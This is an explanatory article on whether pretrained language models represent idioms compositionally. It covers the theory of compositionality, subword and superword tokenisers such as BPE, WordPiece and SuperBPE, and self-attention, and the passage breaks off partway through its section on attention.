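# How pretrained language models represent idioms and other non-compositional expressions

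## What is a non-compositional expression, and what is compositional bias?

An idiom is a conventional expression whose meaning does not follow from its words. Someone who knows "kick", "the" and "bucket", and how English verbs take objects, still has to learn that "kick the bucket" means "die". Linguists call such expressions non-compositional. "Kick the ball" is compositional because a listener can work out its meaning from the parts. Idioms are one kind of multiword expression, a combination of words with some property (often the meaning) that nobody could predict from the words alone. Noun compounds such as "jet lag" and particle verbs such as "take off" are other kinds.

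Pretrained language models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text, mostly by predicting missing or upcoming words. They represent words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Whether the vectors for an idiom capture its figurative meaning, or only a blend of its literal words, is an open research question. In 2022, Ziheng Zeng and Suma Bhat gave a reason to expect a blend, arguing that compositionality is built into the models' design. Judging this argument requires a clear definition of "compositional", because under one common definition the claim is true of every possible model and has no bearing on idioms.

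### The principle of compositionality

The principle says that two things fix the meaning of a complex expression: the meanings of its constituents and the way they combine. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, notes that everyone reads it with a tacit "that's all" clause, so that nothing else plays a part. The logician Richard Montague gave it a mathematical form in 1970. Let F be a grammatical rule that joins expressions e₁ to eₖ, and let m assign meanings to expressions. The language is compositional if every such rule F has a matching operation G on meanings, with

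m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

The usual argument for compositionality is that people understand sentences they have never encountered. Anyone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" will generally understand "the dog is awake", and compositionality would explain why. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) points out that this argument cannot rule out isolated exceptions, and idioms seem to be such exceptions.

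How serious an exception they are depends on choices that the principle leaves open: what counts as structure, what counts as meaning, and what "fix" amounts to. It does not even settle what the parts are. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, observe that a linguist may treat a frozen expression like "a lot of" as a single unit. Do the same with "kick the bucket", make it one long word that happens to contain spaces, and the exception disappears. (The Stanford entry objects that this begs the question unless there are independent, non-semantic grounds for singling idioms out.)

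Formal results make the looseness worse. In 1983 Theo Janssen proved that almost any assignment of meanings becomes compositional if one may replace the grammar. In 1994 Wlodek Zadrozny got a similar result by leaving the strings alone and replacing the meanings. He gave each string s a new meaning μ(s), itself a function, such that for any strings s and t

μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

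The first equation makes the new meanings compositional, and the second recovers the old meaning of any string. The old meanings can be anything, so "kick the bucket" can mean "die". This is why *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which proposes a set of tests for neural networks, calls the bare principle "formally vacuous".

Every language model is also compositional in this bare sense, because it computes its vectors from the tokens it receives and their order. Even if a model gave "kick the bucket" a vector indistinguishable from the one for "die", that vector would still be a function of the parts and their arrangement. Compositionality in this sense therefore doesn't determine how well a model handles idioms. An argument that compositionality harms the handling of idioms needs a narrower version of the principle.

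### Two versions that a model can fail

A narrower version is substitutivity, the principle that replacing a part with a synonym should not change the meaning of the whole. Idioms violate this principle. An "eager beaver" is a keen, hard-working person, but an "impatient rodent" is not, even though the words of the two phrases roughly match. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) turned this pair into a test. A model that has captured the idiom should place "eager beaver" closer to "hardworking person", a synonym of the whole, than to "impatient rodent", which has only synonyms of the parts.

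A failed substitution does not prove that a phrase is an idiom, though. "Carla believes that book thieves steal" may be true while "Carla believes that biblioklepts steal" is false, if Carla doesn't know the word "biblioklept". Exact synonyms are also rare. "Likely" and "probable" mean nearly the same thing, yet "Jacques is probable to leave" sounds ungrammatical.

The other version is localism, in which the meaning of a phrase depends only on its immediate parts and the rule that joins them, not on the surrounding text or on how the parts got their own meanings. Arithmetic works this way. In 14 − (2 + 3), replacing the bracket with 5 doesn't change the result. Natural language is often not local, and Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up*, contrast "I own cats and dogs", which is locally compositional, with "It's raining cats and dogs", where the same three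 words describe the weather. They tested models for localism by trying to predict a phrase's vector from the vectors of its two halves. Unlike substitution, this test needs no matched pairs of phrases, so it can run on almost any text.

Localism is a strict standard, and *Compositionality decomposed* describes it as highly controversial for natural language because context often determines what a word means. "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam" contains no idiom, but readers use "steel beam" to work out that the crane is a machine. A model can therefore depart far from localism, for good reason, and still get every idiom wrong.

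### From "olive oil" to "kick the bucket"

Compositionality is a matter of degree. He and colleagues describe a continuum among noun compounds, with "olive oil" near the transparent end and "eager beaver" near the opaque end. Even "olive oil" requires the reader to infer that the oil is made from olives, an inference nobody makes about "baby oil". Researchers usually place a compound on the continuum by asking people to rate it. In their survey *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models*, Miletić and Schulte im Walde quote average ratings of 4.7 for "birth rate", 4.4 for "insurance policy" and 1.9 for "fairy tale", where higher means more compositional. Raters agreed closely about "birth rate" (a spread of 0.5) and much less about "fairy tale" (1.3). This disagreement affects any score that compares a model with such ratings.

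Idioms also differ in whether their meaning can be divided among their parts, a difference that a single scale hides. Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994), in *Idioms*, objected to equating idiomaticity with non-compositionality. They described idiomatically combining expressions, such as "pull strings", whose meaning is conventional but still distributed over the parts. Similarly, a speaker couldn't predict that "spill the beans" means "reveal a secret", but once they know this, they can see that "spill" corresponds to "reveal" and "beans" to the secret. Such idioms are often called decomposable. "Kick the bucket" and "saw logs" are idiomatic phrases in the narrower sense, because their meanings can't be divided this way. For example, no part of the meaning "die" corresponds to "bucket".

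The two kinds tend to differ in grammar accordingly. Nefdt and Potts give the example "pull legal strings", where "legal" modifies the influence, so "strings" must contribute its own meaning. By contrast, "The bucket, Alex kicked" can only be about a literal bucket.

The difference plausibly matters a good deal for a language model. A model that builds phrases out of words could still represent "spill the beans" roughly correctly if it shifted its vector for "beans" towards "secret" in the right contexts. But in "kick the bucket", no part of the meaning obviously corresponds to "bucket".

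Many idioms also have a literal use. "They made all deals behind closed doors" is about secrecy, while valuables locked behind closed doors are behind actual doors. Researchers call such strings potentially idiomatic expressions. The words and their order are the same in both uses, so no rule that looks only at the phrase can tell them apart. In *MAGPIE*, Haagsma, Bos and Nissim (2020) built what was then the largest English collection of these expressions. The published *MAGPIE Corpus* holds 56,622 instances of 1,756 idiom types, labelled by crowdsourced annotators, and includes literal cases like "I leave work at the end of the day". The figurative use is usually more common. In the selection that Zeng and Bhat drew from the corpus, about 77% of the sentences were idiomatic, so a classifier that always answers "idiomatic" is right about 77% of the time.

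Most individual idioms are rare, but there are so many that idioms as a group are common. Lancaster University's *Time to turn over a new leaf* describes a frequency dictionary of 5,000 English multiword expressions, which range from about 500 occurrences per million words down to 0.1, or one in ten million. The linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that English has around 25,000 idioms. If each occurred only once in ten million words, a reader would still meet an idiom about every 400 words, or roughly once a page. Idioms are likewise frequent in a model's training text, but most particular idioms are rare there, and "kick" and "bucket" appear far more often in their ordinary senses than in "kick the bucket".

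### How a model turns a phrase into a vector

A language model first splits text into tokens, most of which are words or pieces of words. Two widely used methods, byte-pair encoding and WordPiece, keep frequent words whole and split rare ones into fragments. Each token is given a fixed vector, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers (twelve in the smaller version of BERT, a much-studied model that Google released in 2018). In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates each token's vector using information from other tokens. Networks with this design are called transformers.

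Each layer outputs a contextual embedding for each token, which is a vector for that token in that text. "Bucket" has one vector in a sentence about mopping and a different one in a sentence where "kicked the bucket" means "died". Older systems such as Word2Vec use static embeddings, which store one vector per word or expression for all its uses, so "gold mine" has the same vector whether it means a mine with a shaft or a lucrative business.

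BERT is an encoder model. It reads the whole text in both directions and produces vectors for other software to use. Generative models such as the GPT family read from left to right and predict the next token, so in "kick the bucket" only the vectors from "bucket" onwards can reflect the complete idiom. BART, the model that Zeng and Bhat studied, combines an encoder with a decoder, which generates text. Most of the research that Miletić and Schulte im Walde surveyed used encoder-only models. Today's chatbots are generative, so that evidence may not fully apply to them.

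A phrase of n tokens has n vectors at every layer. To compare phrases more easily, researchers pool these vectors into one, usually by taking their average, (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n. Zeng and Bhat averaged over the tokens of an idiom and then over all the sentences that contained it. Others instead use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. Researchers choose the method, and averaging adds a summation that the model itself may never perform.

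To compare two vectors u and v, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles; cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. The vectors of pretrained models tend to lie in a narrow cone, a condition called anisotropy, so even unrelated items look alike. A few "rogue" dimensions with outsized values can have a similar effect. In BART, idioms from different meaning groups, such as "kick the bucket" and "over the moon", had an average cosine distance of 0.038, which is a similarity of about 0.96. For vectors that another model made from the idioms' dictionary definitions, the distance was 0.239. Zeng and Bhat took the small figure as a sign that BART barely separates the meanings. They may be right, but anisotropy would produce small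 distances in any case. A raw similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two random phrases are in the same model. Liu and Neubig adjust for this, as do He and colleagues.

### Zeng and Bhat's hypothesis

Compositional bias is a tendency, whatever its cause, to represent a phrase by combining the literal meanings of its words. *Compositionality decomposed* uses the term more narrowly, for a learner's tendency to apply rules, and tests for it on exceptions to those rules. A child who says "goed" for "went" has learned the past-tense rule and applied it too widely. A model that treats "see red" as a remark about colour vision would be making the same sort of mistake.

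In *Getting BART to Ride the Idiomatic Train*, Zeng and Bhat (2022) offered the following explanation for such a bias, given here in steps.

1. Tokenisers assume compositionality. Byte-pair encoding and WordPiece treat even a single word as something whose meaning the model can derive from its pieces.
2. Self-attention makes the vector of a word a weighted sum of the vectors of the words in its context.
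3. The vectors for phrases, and even for whole sentences, are therefore compositional overall.
4. Each idiom is rare, which makes a good representation harder still to obtain.

They concluded, as a hypothesis, that built-in compositionality and rarity hinder the representation of idioms.

The argument depends on which sense of compositionality step 3 uses. In the bare sense, step 3 is true but poses no problem for idioms. If it means that a phrase's vector is roughly a fixed blend of its words' literal vectors, that would be a problem for idioms, but it doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2 as they stand. A tokeniser determines which units a model reads, but not necessarily what the model does with them. A weighted sum of vectors that already include information from their context is also different from a sum of dictionary meanings.

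Step 4, unlike the other steps, concerns the training data, and it would predict poor idiom vectors even in a model with no compositional tendency. Zeng and Bhat found that BART grouped idioms by shared words more than by shared meaning. This result fits their hypothesis, but it fits rarity alone, or an effect of the averaging, about as well.

In discussing human language processing, Nefdt and Potts distinguish process compositionality from state compositionality. Process compositionality means that people actually compute a meaning from the parts. State compositionality means that an analyst can break the result down into parts, whether or not anybody computed it that way. The hypothesis is about process, but finding that a phrase's vector resembles some combination of its words' vectors establishes state compositionality at most.

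### Three readings of the limit

The claim that language models are limited in how they represent idioms can mean three different things, and Zeng and Bhat switch between them. The section that sets out their argument is headed "The Inability to Represent Idiomatic Expressions", but in the argument itself they describe only a hindrance.

The strongest reading is that a transformer *cannot* represent idiomatic meaning, however long anyone trains it. Supporting this would take a proof about the architecture that covers every possible setting of its parameters, and no number of failures by trained models can provide that. *Compositionality decomposed* makes the same point about negative results, which show only that "this exact model instance" did not capture something in this exact case. Refuting the claim is far easier, because it takes only one transformer that demonstrably represents idiomatic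 meaning. Zeng and Bhat's own remedy is already evidence against the claim, since they obtained much better idiom vectors by training a small add-on module while leaving BART's tokeniser and self-attention unchanged.

A weaker reading is that models *tend not to learn* an idiom's meaning from ordinary text. Relevant evidence includes whether a model uses and explains idioms correctly, whether its errors fall on the rare ones, and whether more data, larger models or different training objectives reduce those errors. Zeng and Bhat asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, questions about 75 idioms, and it got 37 wrong. When asked whether someone who wants to be ahead of the game should study early or procrastinate, it chose procrastination. This is some evidence of a failure to learn, but newer models have long since overtaken GPT-3, and a single question per idiom cannot distinguish not knowing the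 phrase from a slip in answering. A failure to learn could also result from too few examples rather than compositional bias.

The remaining possibility is that the model computes the expression's meaning, but the vector researchers extract doesn't preserve it. The meaning might be present at one token but lost when token vectors are averaged, or present in an early layer when the researcher used the last. Miletić and Schulte im Walde suggest that some of BERT's weak scores may reflect poor use of the information the model encodes. Evidence for this would be a model that translates or continues an idiom correctly while its pooled vector has the wrong nearest neighbours, or another layer or token from which the meaning can be recovered.

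However, recovering information about an idiom from a model's vectors is only weak evidence that the model knows the idiom. Zeng and Bhat trained a simple classifier on BART's vectors to tell idiomatic from literal uses, and it was right about 94% of the time. When they replaced each idiom with a blank, the classifier still reached 86% using only the surrounding words, so most of its accuracy could be achieved without the idiom. Interventions get around this problem. A researcher alters the vectors inside the network and checks whether the output changes from the figurative meaning to the literal one, which would show that the model was using the altered information.

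## Does splitting text into subwords make a model treat phrases as compositional?

Zeng and Bhat's argument starts from the claim that byte-pair encoding and WordPiece assume compositionality, both for phrases and within words. Both algorithms count which strings occur side by side and use no information about meaning, so whether they impose compositionality depends on what a model can still do with the tokens it gets.

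### How the two algorithms build a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Earlier translation systems had a fixed vocabulary and fell back on a dictionary for any word outside it. The paper's stated intuition, that many kinds of word can be translated through smaller units, is something like compositionality, but the algorithm itself uses only frequency. It starts from single characters (strictly, bytes), joins the most frequent pair of neighbours everywhere it occurs, adds the result to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

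Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, part of an online course on language models, uses a toy corpus small enough to work through by hand. It contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. BPE's first four merges are as follows.

| Merge | Most frequent pairs | New token | How the five words now look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u+g 20, p+u 17, u+n 16 | ug | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
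| 2 | u+n 16, h+ug 15, p+u 12 | un | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h+ug 15, p+un 12 | hug | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |
| 4 | p+un 12, hug+s 5, p+ug 5 | pun | hug, p·ug, pun, b·un, hug·s |

To tokenise a new word, BPE replays its merges in the order it learned them. "Bugs" comes out as b·ug·s.

Google's WordPiece, which BERT uses, also merges pairs, but it ranks them by a different score:

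score(a, b) = count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b)).

The division favours pairs whose parts rarely occur apart. In the toy corpus "u" occurs 36 times and "g" 20 times, so u+g scores 20/(36 × 20) = 1/36. The pair g+s occurs only 5 times, but "s" never occurs without "g" before it, so it scores 5/(20 × 5) = 1/20 and WordPiece merges it first. WordPiece also splits new words differently, by repeatedly taking the longest piece in its vocabulary. After three merges it splits "bugs" as b·u·gs. (Google never released its training code, so this is Hugging Face's reconstruction from the published literature.)

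Neither split of "bugs" is related to insects. The piece "ug" also appears in "hug" and "pug", which share no relevant meaning. A piece sometimes matches a meaningful unit, like the "s" in "hugs", but neither algorithm is designed to find such units.

The question usually doesn't arise, because common words aren't split. In *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding*, Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested vocabularies of about 41,000 to 131,000 tokens on 5 GB of text and found that BPE and WordPiece both turned well over 90% of the word-sized chunks into single tokens. An idiom made of everyday words, like "kick the bucket", will normally reach the model as whole words.

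### Why "kick the bucket" never becomes one token

Before BPE counts anything, a step called pre-tokenisation cuts the text into chunks, mostly at spaces, and BPE can't merge across chunks. A space usually stays attached to the word after it, so "kick the bucket" becomes "kick", " the" and " bucket". BPE can join all the letters of " bucket" into one token, but it can't join " the" to " bucket", so the phrase takes at least three tokens however often it appears in the training text.

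This rule also limits how far BPE can compress text. Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) calculated in *SuperBPE* that, on their mostly English data, even an unlimited vocabulary with a token for every word would average only 4.68 bytes of text per token, which is the average length of a word.

The rule saves a great deal of memory, because with word-sized chunks the training program can store " the" once along with its count. Dropping the rule altogether also works badly. BPE is greedy and can't undo its early merges, and without the rule many of its tokens join the end of one word to the start of the next. Schmidt and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 18 tokenisers in which the one without pre-tokenisation led to the worst model performance.

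The rule has more to do with spelling than with meaning, though. "Spacesuit helmet" is two words in English, but its German equivalent, "Raumanzughelm", is one. Chinese uses no spaces, so a Chinese token can cover several words; the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o has a single token meaning "entertainment website". If idioms were hard because they lack a single token, a frequent enough Chinese idiom could avoid the problem while its English equivalent could not. Liu and colleagues remark that multiword tokens don't seem to have held models back in Chinese or Japanese, but their remark is about general performance, not idioms.

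### What a missing token leaves open

Zeng and Bhat's claim about tokenisers covers two situations with different consequences. When a tokeniser cuts a word into pieces, the model has to combine them to get the word's meaning, because no single piece carries it. A phrase whose words are kept separate lacks only an input vector of its own, and each word in it still has a usable meaning.

How little the second situation settles is easier to see in symbols. Let t₁, …, tₙ be the tokens of a text and E a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside information about position, the model computes

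xᵢ = E[tᵢ], and then (h₁, …, hₙ) = f(x₁, …, xₙ),

where f stands for all its layers. The tokeniser decides which rows of E the model looks up. Since "kick the bucket" has no row, the meaning "die" can't come from the table. It can still come from f, if training has made f respond to those three rows together in a way that it doesn't respond to any of them alone. Tokenisation places no restriction on f (and there is evidence, covered later, that early layers do merge several tokens into one meaning).

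Models learn the meanings of words that are split into pieces, which is a good argument against the idea that splitting imposes compositionality. A model that learns what "bugs" means from b·ug·s has learned an arbitrary link between a sequence of tokens and a meaning, the same kind of link an idiom requires. Some language models have no tokeniser and take raw bytes as input, so they must learn practically every word this way. If processing something in parts prevented a network from learning a meaning that the parts don't predict, these models could hardly learn any vocabulary.

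The lack of a single input vector for the whole idiom can still be a disadvantage. The row for " bucket" changes every time the training text mentions a pail, so it will mostly reflect pails, and the layers have to learn the idiomatic meaning from however many examples of the idiom the text contains. That could well make idioms slower to learn, which would help explain why models *tend not to learn* idiomatic meanings, but it doesn't support the claim that they cannot represent them.

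### What happens when a tokeniser breaks up a compound

Researchers can use closed compounds, which English writes as one word, to measure how much damage bad splits do. In *Will it Unblend?*, Pinter, Jacobs and Eisenstein (2020) collected words that were new to the New York Times, so BERT was unlikely to have learned them. Their set had 121 transparent compounds such as "quizmaker", 49 opaque ones such as "deathbox" (a dangerous car), and 142 blends, in which the source words overlap or lose letters, such as "shoptics", from "shop" and "optics".

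For each word, Miletić and Schulte im Walde made a second version of its original sentence with the source words written separately, so that "quizmaker" became "quiz maker". They averaged BERT's vectors over the pieces of the new word, averaged the vectors of the separate words, and compared the two averages at every layer. For both transparent and opaque compounds, the averages were very similar at every layer, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Similarity was highest in the eleventh of BERT's twelve layers and somewhat higher for transparent compounds than for opaque ones. It was much lower for blends, especially in the lower layers.

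WordPiece found exactly the right boundaries in only 34% of the compounds. To test whether this segmentation was responsible, Pinter and colleagues supplied correct boundaries by hand, feeding "shoptics" to BERT as sh·op·tics, but the results hardly changed. Missing letters had a larger effect. When a program turned the ordinary compounds into artificial blends ("junk" and "time" became "junime"), their similarity fell to nearly the level of the real blends. BERT could evidently handle badly placed boundaries as long as all the letters were there.

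This is decent evidence that fragmentation does little harm inside words, but it is weaker evidence about how BERT handles opaque meaning. If the vector for "deathbox" resembles the average for "death box" in the same sentence, the spelling makes little difference, but the similarity doesn't show whether either version captures the meaning "dangerous car". Part of the similarity must also come from the shared sentence, and part from anisotropy. And since these words were new, they had no conventional meaning for BERT to learn.

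In their survey, Miletić and Schulte im Walde conclude that splitting words into subwords is "generally not detrimental" to representations of multiword expressions. They mention an exception, a study of German closed compounds in which splitting the text at constituent boundaries improved results on some evaluations.

### Tokens that cross spaces

A more direct test of the tokeniser's role is to let tokens span spaces and see what changes. Two groups did this independently in 2025, and both called the resulting multiword tokens superwords.

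Liu and colleagues' method, SuperBPE, has two stages. The first runs ordinary BPE, with merges only within words, until the vocabulary reaches size t, the transition point. The second allows merges across spaces and continues until the vocabulary reaches its final size T. Setting t = T gives ordinary BPE, and t = 0 gives the version without pre-tokenisation, which works badly. The tokeniser already has most common words as tokens when the second stage begins, so that stage mainly joins whole words. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens with BPE and 7 with SuperBPE.

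They then trained models with about 8 billion parameters from scratch, one with a BPE tokeniser and the others with SuperBPE. All had a vocabulary of 200,000 and used the same amount of training computation, enough to train the BPE model on about 330 billion tokens. The best SuperBPE model, with t = 180,000, averaged 43.8% over 30 benchmark tasks, against 39.8% for BPE, and scored higher on 25 of them. It also needed 27% less computation to process the same amount of text. With an earlier transition, at t = 80,000, the SuperBPE model needed 35% less computation than BPE, but its average score was only 3.1 points higher.

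Most of this gain comes from multiple-choice tasks, where the SuperBPE model's scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Accuracy went from 33.2% to 54.4% on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions with four options, and from 33.5% to 53.8% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options. Scores barely changed on trivia questions that require the model to write out the answer (60.6% to 61.3% on TriviaQA, 42.1% to 41.8% on Jeopardy). Broader knowledge should have raised the trivia scores too, so much of the gain may reflect better handling of the multiple-choice format rather than better representations of meaning. The only statistically significant loss was a drop from 77.0% to 70.6% on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage.

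At equal size, SuperBPE didn't improve the model's general ability to predict text either. Liu and colleagues measured this in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text (lower is better). BPE scored 0.7465 and SuperBPE 0.7482. SuperBPE's efficiency savings allowed for a larger model, with 11 billion parameters, which scored 0.7445. SuperBPE didn't do better at equal size partly because it absorbs easy words like "the", "of" and "to" into longer tokens, so its model gets less credit for predicting them. With those three tokens excluded, SuperBPE's score was 0.02 better than BPE's.

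BoundlessBPE, the method of Schmidt and colleagues, has no fixed transition point. It allows a "supermerge" between two neighbouring chunks once each has become a single token, and at every step it carries out whichever ordinary merge or supermerge is most frequent. Their worked example happens to be an idiomatic phrase, "Tip of the hat". The letters of " of" and " the" come together early, the two words then join, and the phrase ends up as

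Tip · of the · hat.

The new token doesn't match the grammar of the phrase, in which "the" belongs with "hat". In the largest run, with a vocabulary of 131,072, supermerges made up 31.3% of all merges, and the tokeniser fit about 20% more text into each token than ordinary ones did. The evaluation measured only compression and how evenly the tokens are used, so it doesn't show whether a model processes such phrases any better.

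Training these tokenisers used to be slow because the program had to keep entire documents in memory to find phrases. Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026), in *Faster Superword Tokenization*, fixed this by first training ordinary BPE and then collecting runs of neighbouring words that are each a single token. The program stores each distinct run once, with its count, as ordinary BPE does with words. For BoundlessBPE, this cut training on 1 GB of text from 4.7 days of processor time to 603 seconds, and their version of SuperBPE took 593 seconds. They also showed that the two methods produce the same tokens if both use the same numbers of ordinary merges and supermerges, and SuperBPE joins only whole words in its second stage. In BoundlessBPE, the counts determine those numbers, whereas SuperBPE's user has to choose them.

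### Which phrases get a token

Liu and colleagues say that superword tokens often capture multiword expressions, and some of their examples fit, including "by the way", "by accident", "for a living" and "in the long run". These phrases are conventional, and "by the way" is fairly opaque. But many other superword tokens are merely frequent sequences. The largest group in the paper's breakdown by part of speech, with 906 tokens, is a noun followed by a preposition, as in "case of" and "emphasis on". The next largest, with 566, is a verb followed by an article, as in "reached a" and "discovered the". Only 18 tokens have the pattern of "in the long run", and the common patterns don't include verb, article and noun, as in "kick the bucket" and "spill the beans".

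Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this, describing superwords as "not necessarily semantically cohesive". Part of their purpose is to spread " the" over tokens like " the car" and " the house", which makes token frequencies more even. *Length-MAX Tokenizer for Language Models* (2025) presents a third tokeniser that produces a similar mixture. Its multiword tokens include "as well as", "in the midst of" and "New York City", and the paper states that it does not attribute any effect on quality to them.

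Opaque idioms seldom get their own tokens because BPE selects tokens by frequency and most of these idioms are rare. SuperBPE's tokeniser learned from 10 GB of text, or about 2 billion words at the average length given above. An idiom that occurs once in ten million words would appear there about 200 times and would compete with sequences like "position of the". BPE also joins only two tokens at a time, so "kick the" or "the bucket" would have to become a token before the full phrase could. "Kicked the bucket" would need yet another token. Liu and colleagues also capped tokens at four words, after finding that uncapped tokenisers created tokens for boilerplate such as "You are commenting using your". The cap had no measurable effect on the trained models, but it excludes "kill two birds with one stone" however common it is.

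Apart from a logarithm and a constant, WordPiece's score is the same as pointwise mutual information, a standard statistic for finding words that belong together. If a tokeniser applied the score across spaces, it would rank "eager beaver" far above "of the", because "beaver" is rare and probably follows "eager" in a good share of its uses. *SupraTok* (2025) sets out to find multiword expressions because linguists regard them as basic to how people process language.

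A model can do well with multiword tokens, and perhaps better than without them, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of these superword tokenisers helps it understand idioms. None of the 30 tasks in the SuperBPE evaluation is about idioms, and the 2026 speed-up came with no new tests of language ability. *Adaptive Frequency Threshold Byte Pair Encoding* (2026) compares its own tokeniser with SuperBPE, but only on general-language benchmarks covering yes/no questions, common sense and pronoun resolution. The two scored 61.7% and 61.5% on the yes/no questions.

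### Giving each idiom its own token

An older proposal assigns tokens to idioms by hand instead of by frequency. Hashempour and Villavicencio (2020), in *Leveraging Contextual Embeddings and Idiom Principle for Detecting Idiomaticity*, based this on the linguist John Sinclair's idiom principle, which holds that speakers have many half-prepared phrases available as single choices. They reduced every word of the British National Corpus, about 100 million words, to its dictionary form and joined the parts of each target expression, so that "blow the whistle" became "blow_whistle". They trained three models on this text: Word2Vec, BERT, and Context2Vec, an older kind of network that represents the sentence around a word. They then tested whether the models could distinguish idiomatic from literal uses of verb–noun expressions by giving each new sentence the label of the most similar labelled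 sentence.

The scores below are F-scores, which combine the share of a class's cases that a system finds with how often it is right when it picks that class. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Average, ordinary tokens | Average, one token per idiom | Literal uses only, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| Context2Vec | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.71 |
| BERT | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.64 |

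Only Context2Vec clearly gained, but the comparison was uneven because the ordinary models were existing ones trained on far more text. The ordinary BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words, over thirty times as many as the new version, so similar scores could hide a real benefit. Unlike the ordinary models, the new ones were also trained on simplified text, which could have helped any of them. Context2Vec's vector describes the words around the expression, so its improvement doesn't show that the idiom itself got a better vector. Zeng and Bhat's experiment with blanked-out idioms showed that a model can do well on this task using the surrounding words alone.

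Hashempour and Villavicencio suspected that joining the words of an expression did not help BERT because it creates a rare unit, and BERT represents rare words poorly. An idiom with a frequency of one in ten million occurs about ten times in 100 million words, so the model has to learn its new vector from about ten sentences. With ordinary tokens, the model can start from what it knows about "blow" and "whistle", which helps somewhat with a decomposable idiom and greatly with a literal sentence.

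Inflection adds to the problem because "blows the whistle" and "blew the whistle" would be separate tokens, each even rarer, unless someone removes the inflections first. Hashempour and Villavicencio did this, which also removed tense and number from the text. Their joined units can also erase useful distinctions. Their examples for "kick heel" are an idiomatic use, in which a man has to "kick my heels" until a meeting ends, and a literal one, in which a bullock is "kicking up his heels". The word "up" helps a reader tell the two apart, but the unit "kick heel" omits it.

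A token is an unbroken string, so a token for "pull strings" also wouldn't match "pull legal strings". Someone would also have to list the idioms in advance. Jackendoff estimated that English has 25,000, which would take up an eighth of a 200,000-token vocabulary, not counting inflected forms.

The most basic limitation is that literal and idiomatic uses share the token. "The bullets were hitting the road" and "The Ulster Society are about to hit the road" both contain the unit "hit_road", which has one input vector for both meanings. The layers above still have to use context to determine which meaning applies, just as they do when the words are separate. The same would be true with a SuperBPE token.

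To find out how much it hurts a model to lack tokens for idioms, somebody would have to train two otherwise identical models on the same text, give one of them tokens for a few hundred opaque idioms, and compare the two on those idioms and on equally rare ones without tokens. Training the models would be expensive, although the tokenisers are now cheap to build. The best evidence is still from Zeng and Bhat, who decided against idiom tokens and improved BART's idiom vectors with an add-on module instead.

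## Does self-attention force the meaning of a phrase to be a sum of its words?

Tokenisation doesn't prevent the layers from representing "kick the bucket" as an idiom, so Zeng and Bhat's argument depends on their point about the weighted sums in self-attention. Self-attention computes weighted sums, but this doesn't make phrase vectors compositional, because the weights change with the words and attention is only half of each layer.

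### One layer in equations

Let xᵢ be the vector at position i when it enters a layer. An attention head multiplies it by three matrices, Q, K and V, whose entries the model learned in training:

qᵢ = Qxᵢ, kᵢ = Kxᵢ, vᵢ = Vxᵢ.

These are the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query at position i with the key at each position j, where r is the number of entries in a query or key:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √r.

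A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ).

The head then averages the values using these weights, and a fourth learned matrix, O, converts the average back to the size of xᵢ:

headᵢ = O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (OV)xⱼ.

In BERT the sums run over every position in the text. In a left-to-right model they stop at position i.

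A layer has several heads, and aᵢ stands for the sum of their outputs. The layer adds aᵢ to the vector already at position i, and then adds the output of an MLP layer, which works on each position separately:

yᵢ = xᵢ + aᵢ

xᵢ′ = yᵢ + W₂ σ(W₁ yᵢ).

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, xᵢ′ is the vector that the next layer receives, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry. A simple choice for σ is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Each entry of σ(W₁yᵢ) is the output of one unit, or neuron. Every layer adds to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially these equations, which leave out some constants and a rescaling step called layer normalisation, neither of which matters here.

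### What a fixed average cannot do

Zeng and Bhat note that, for given weights, an attention head outputs a weighted average of linearly transformed token vectors. If those weights were fixed and the network had no other components, it couldn't represent an idiom properly.

Take any direction in the vector space that is supposed to stand for "die", and let D(verb, noun) be how far the vector at the noun points along it. With fixed weights, the verb and the noun each make their own contribution and the two add up, so

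D(kick, bucket) + D(fill, ball) = D(kick, ball) + D(fill, bucket).

Kicking a ball, filling a bucket and filling a ball (with air, say) have nothing to do with dying. If D is 0 for all three phrases, D(kick, bucket) must be 0 too. Adding more linear layers doesn't change this, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

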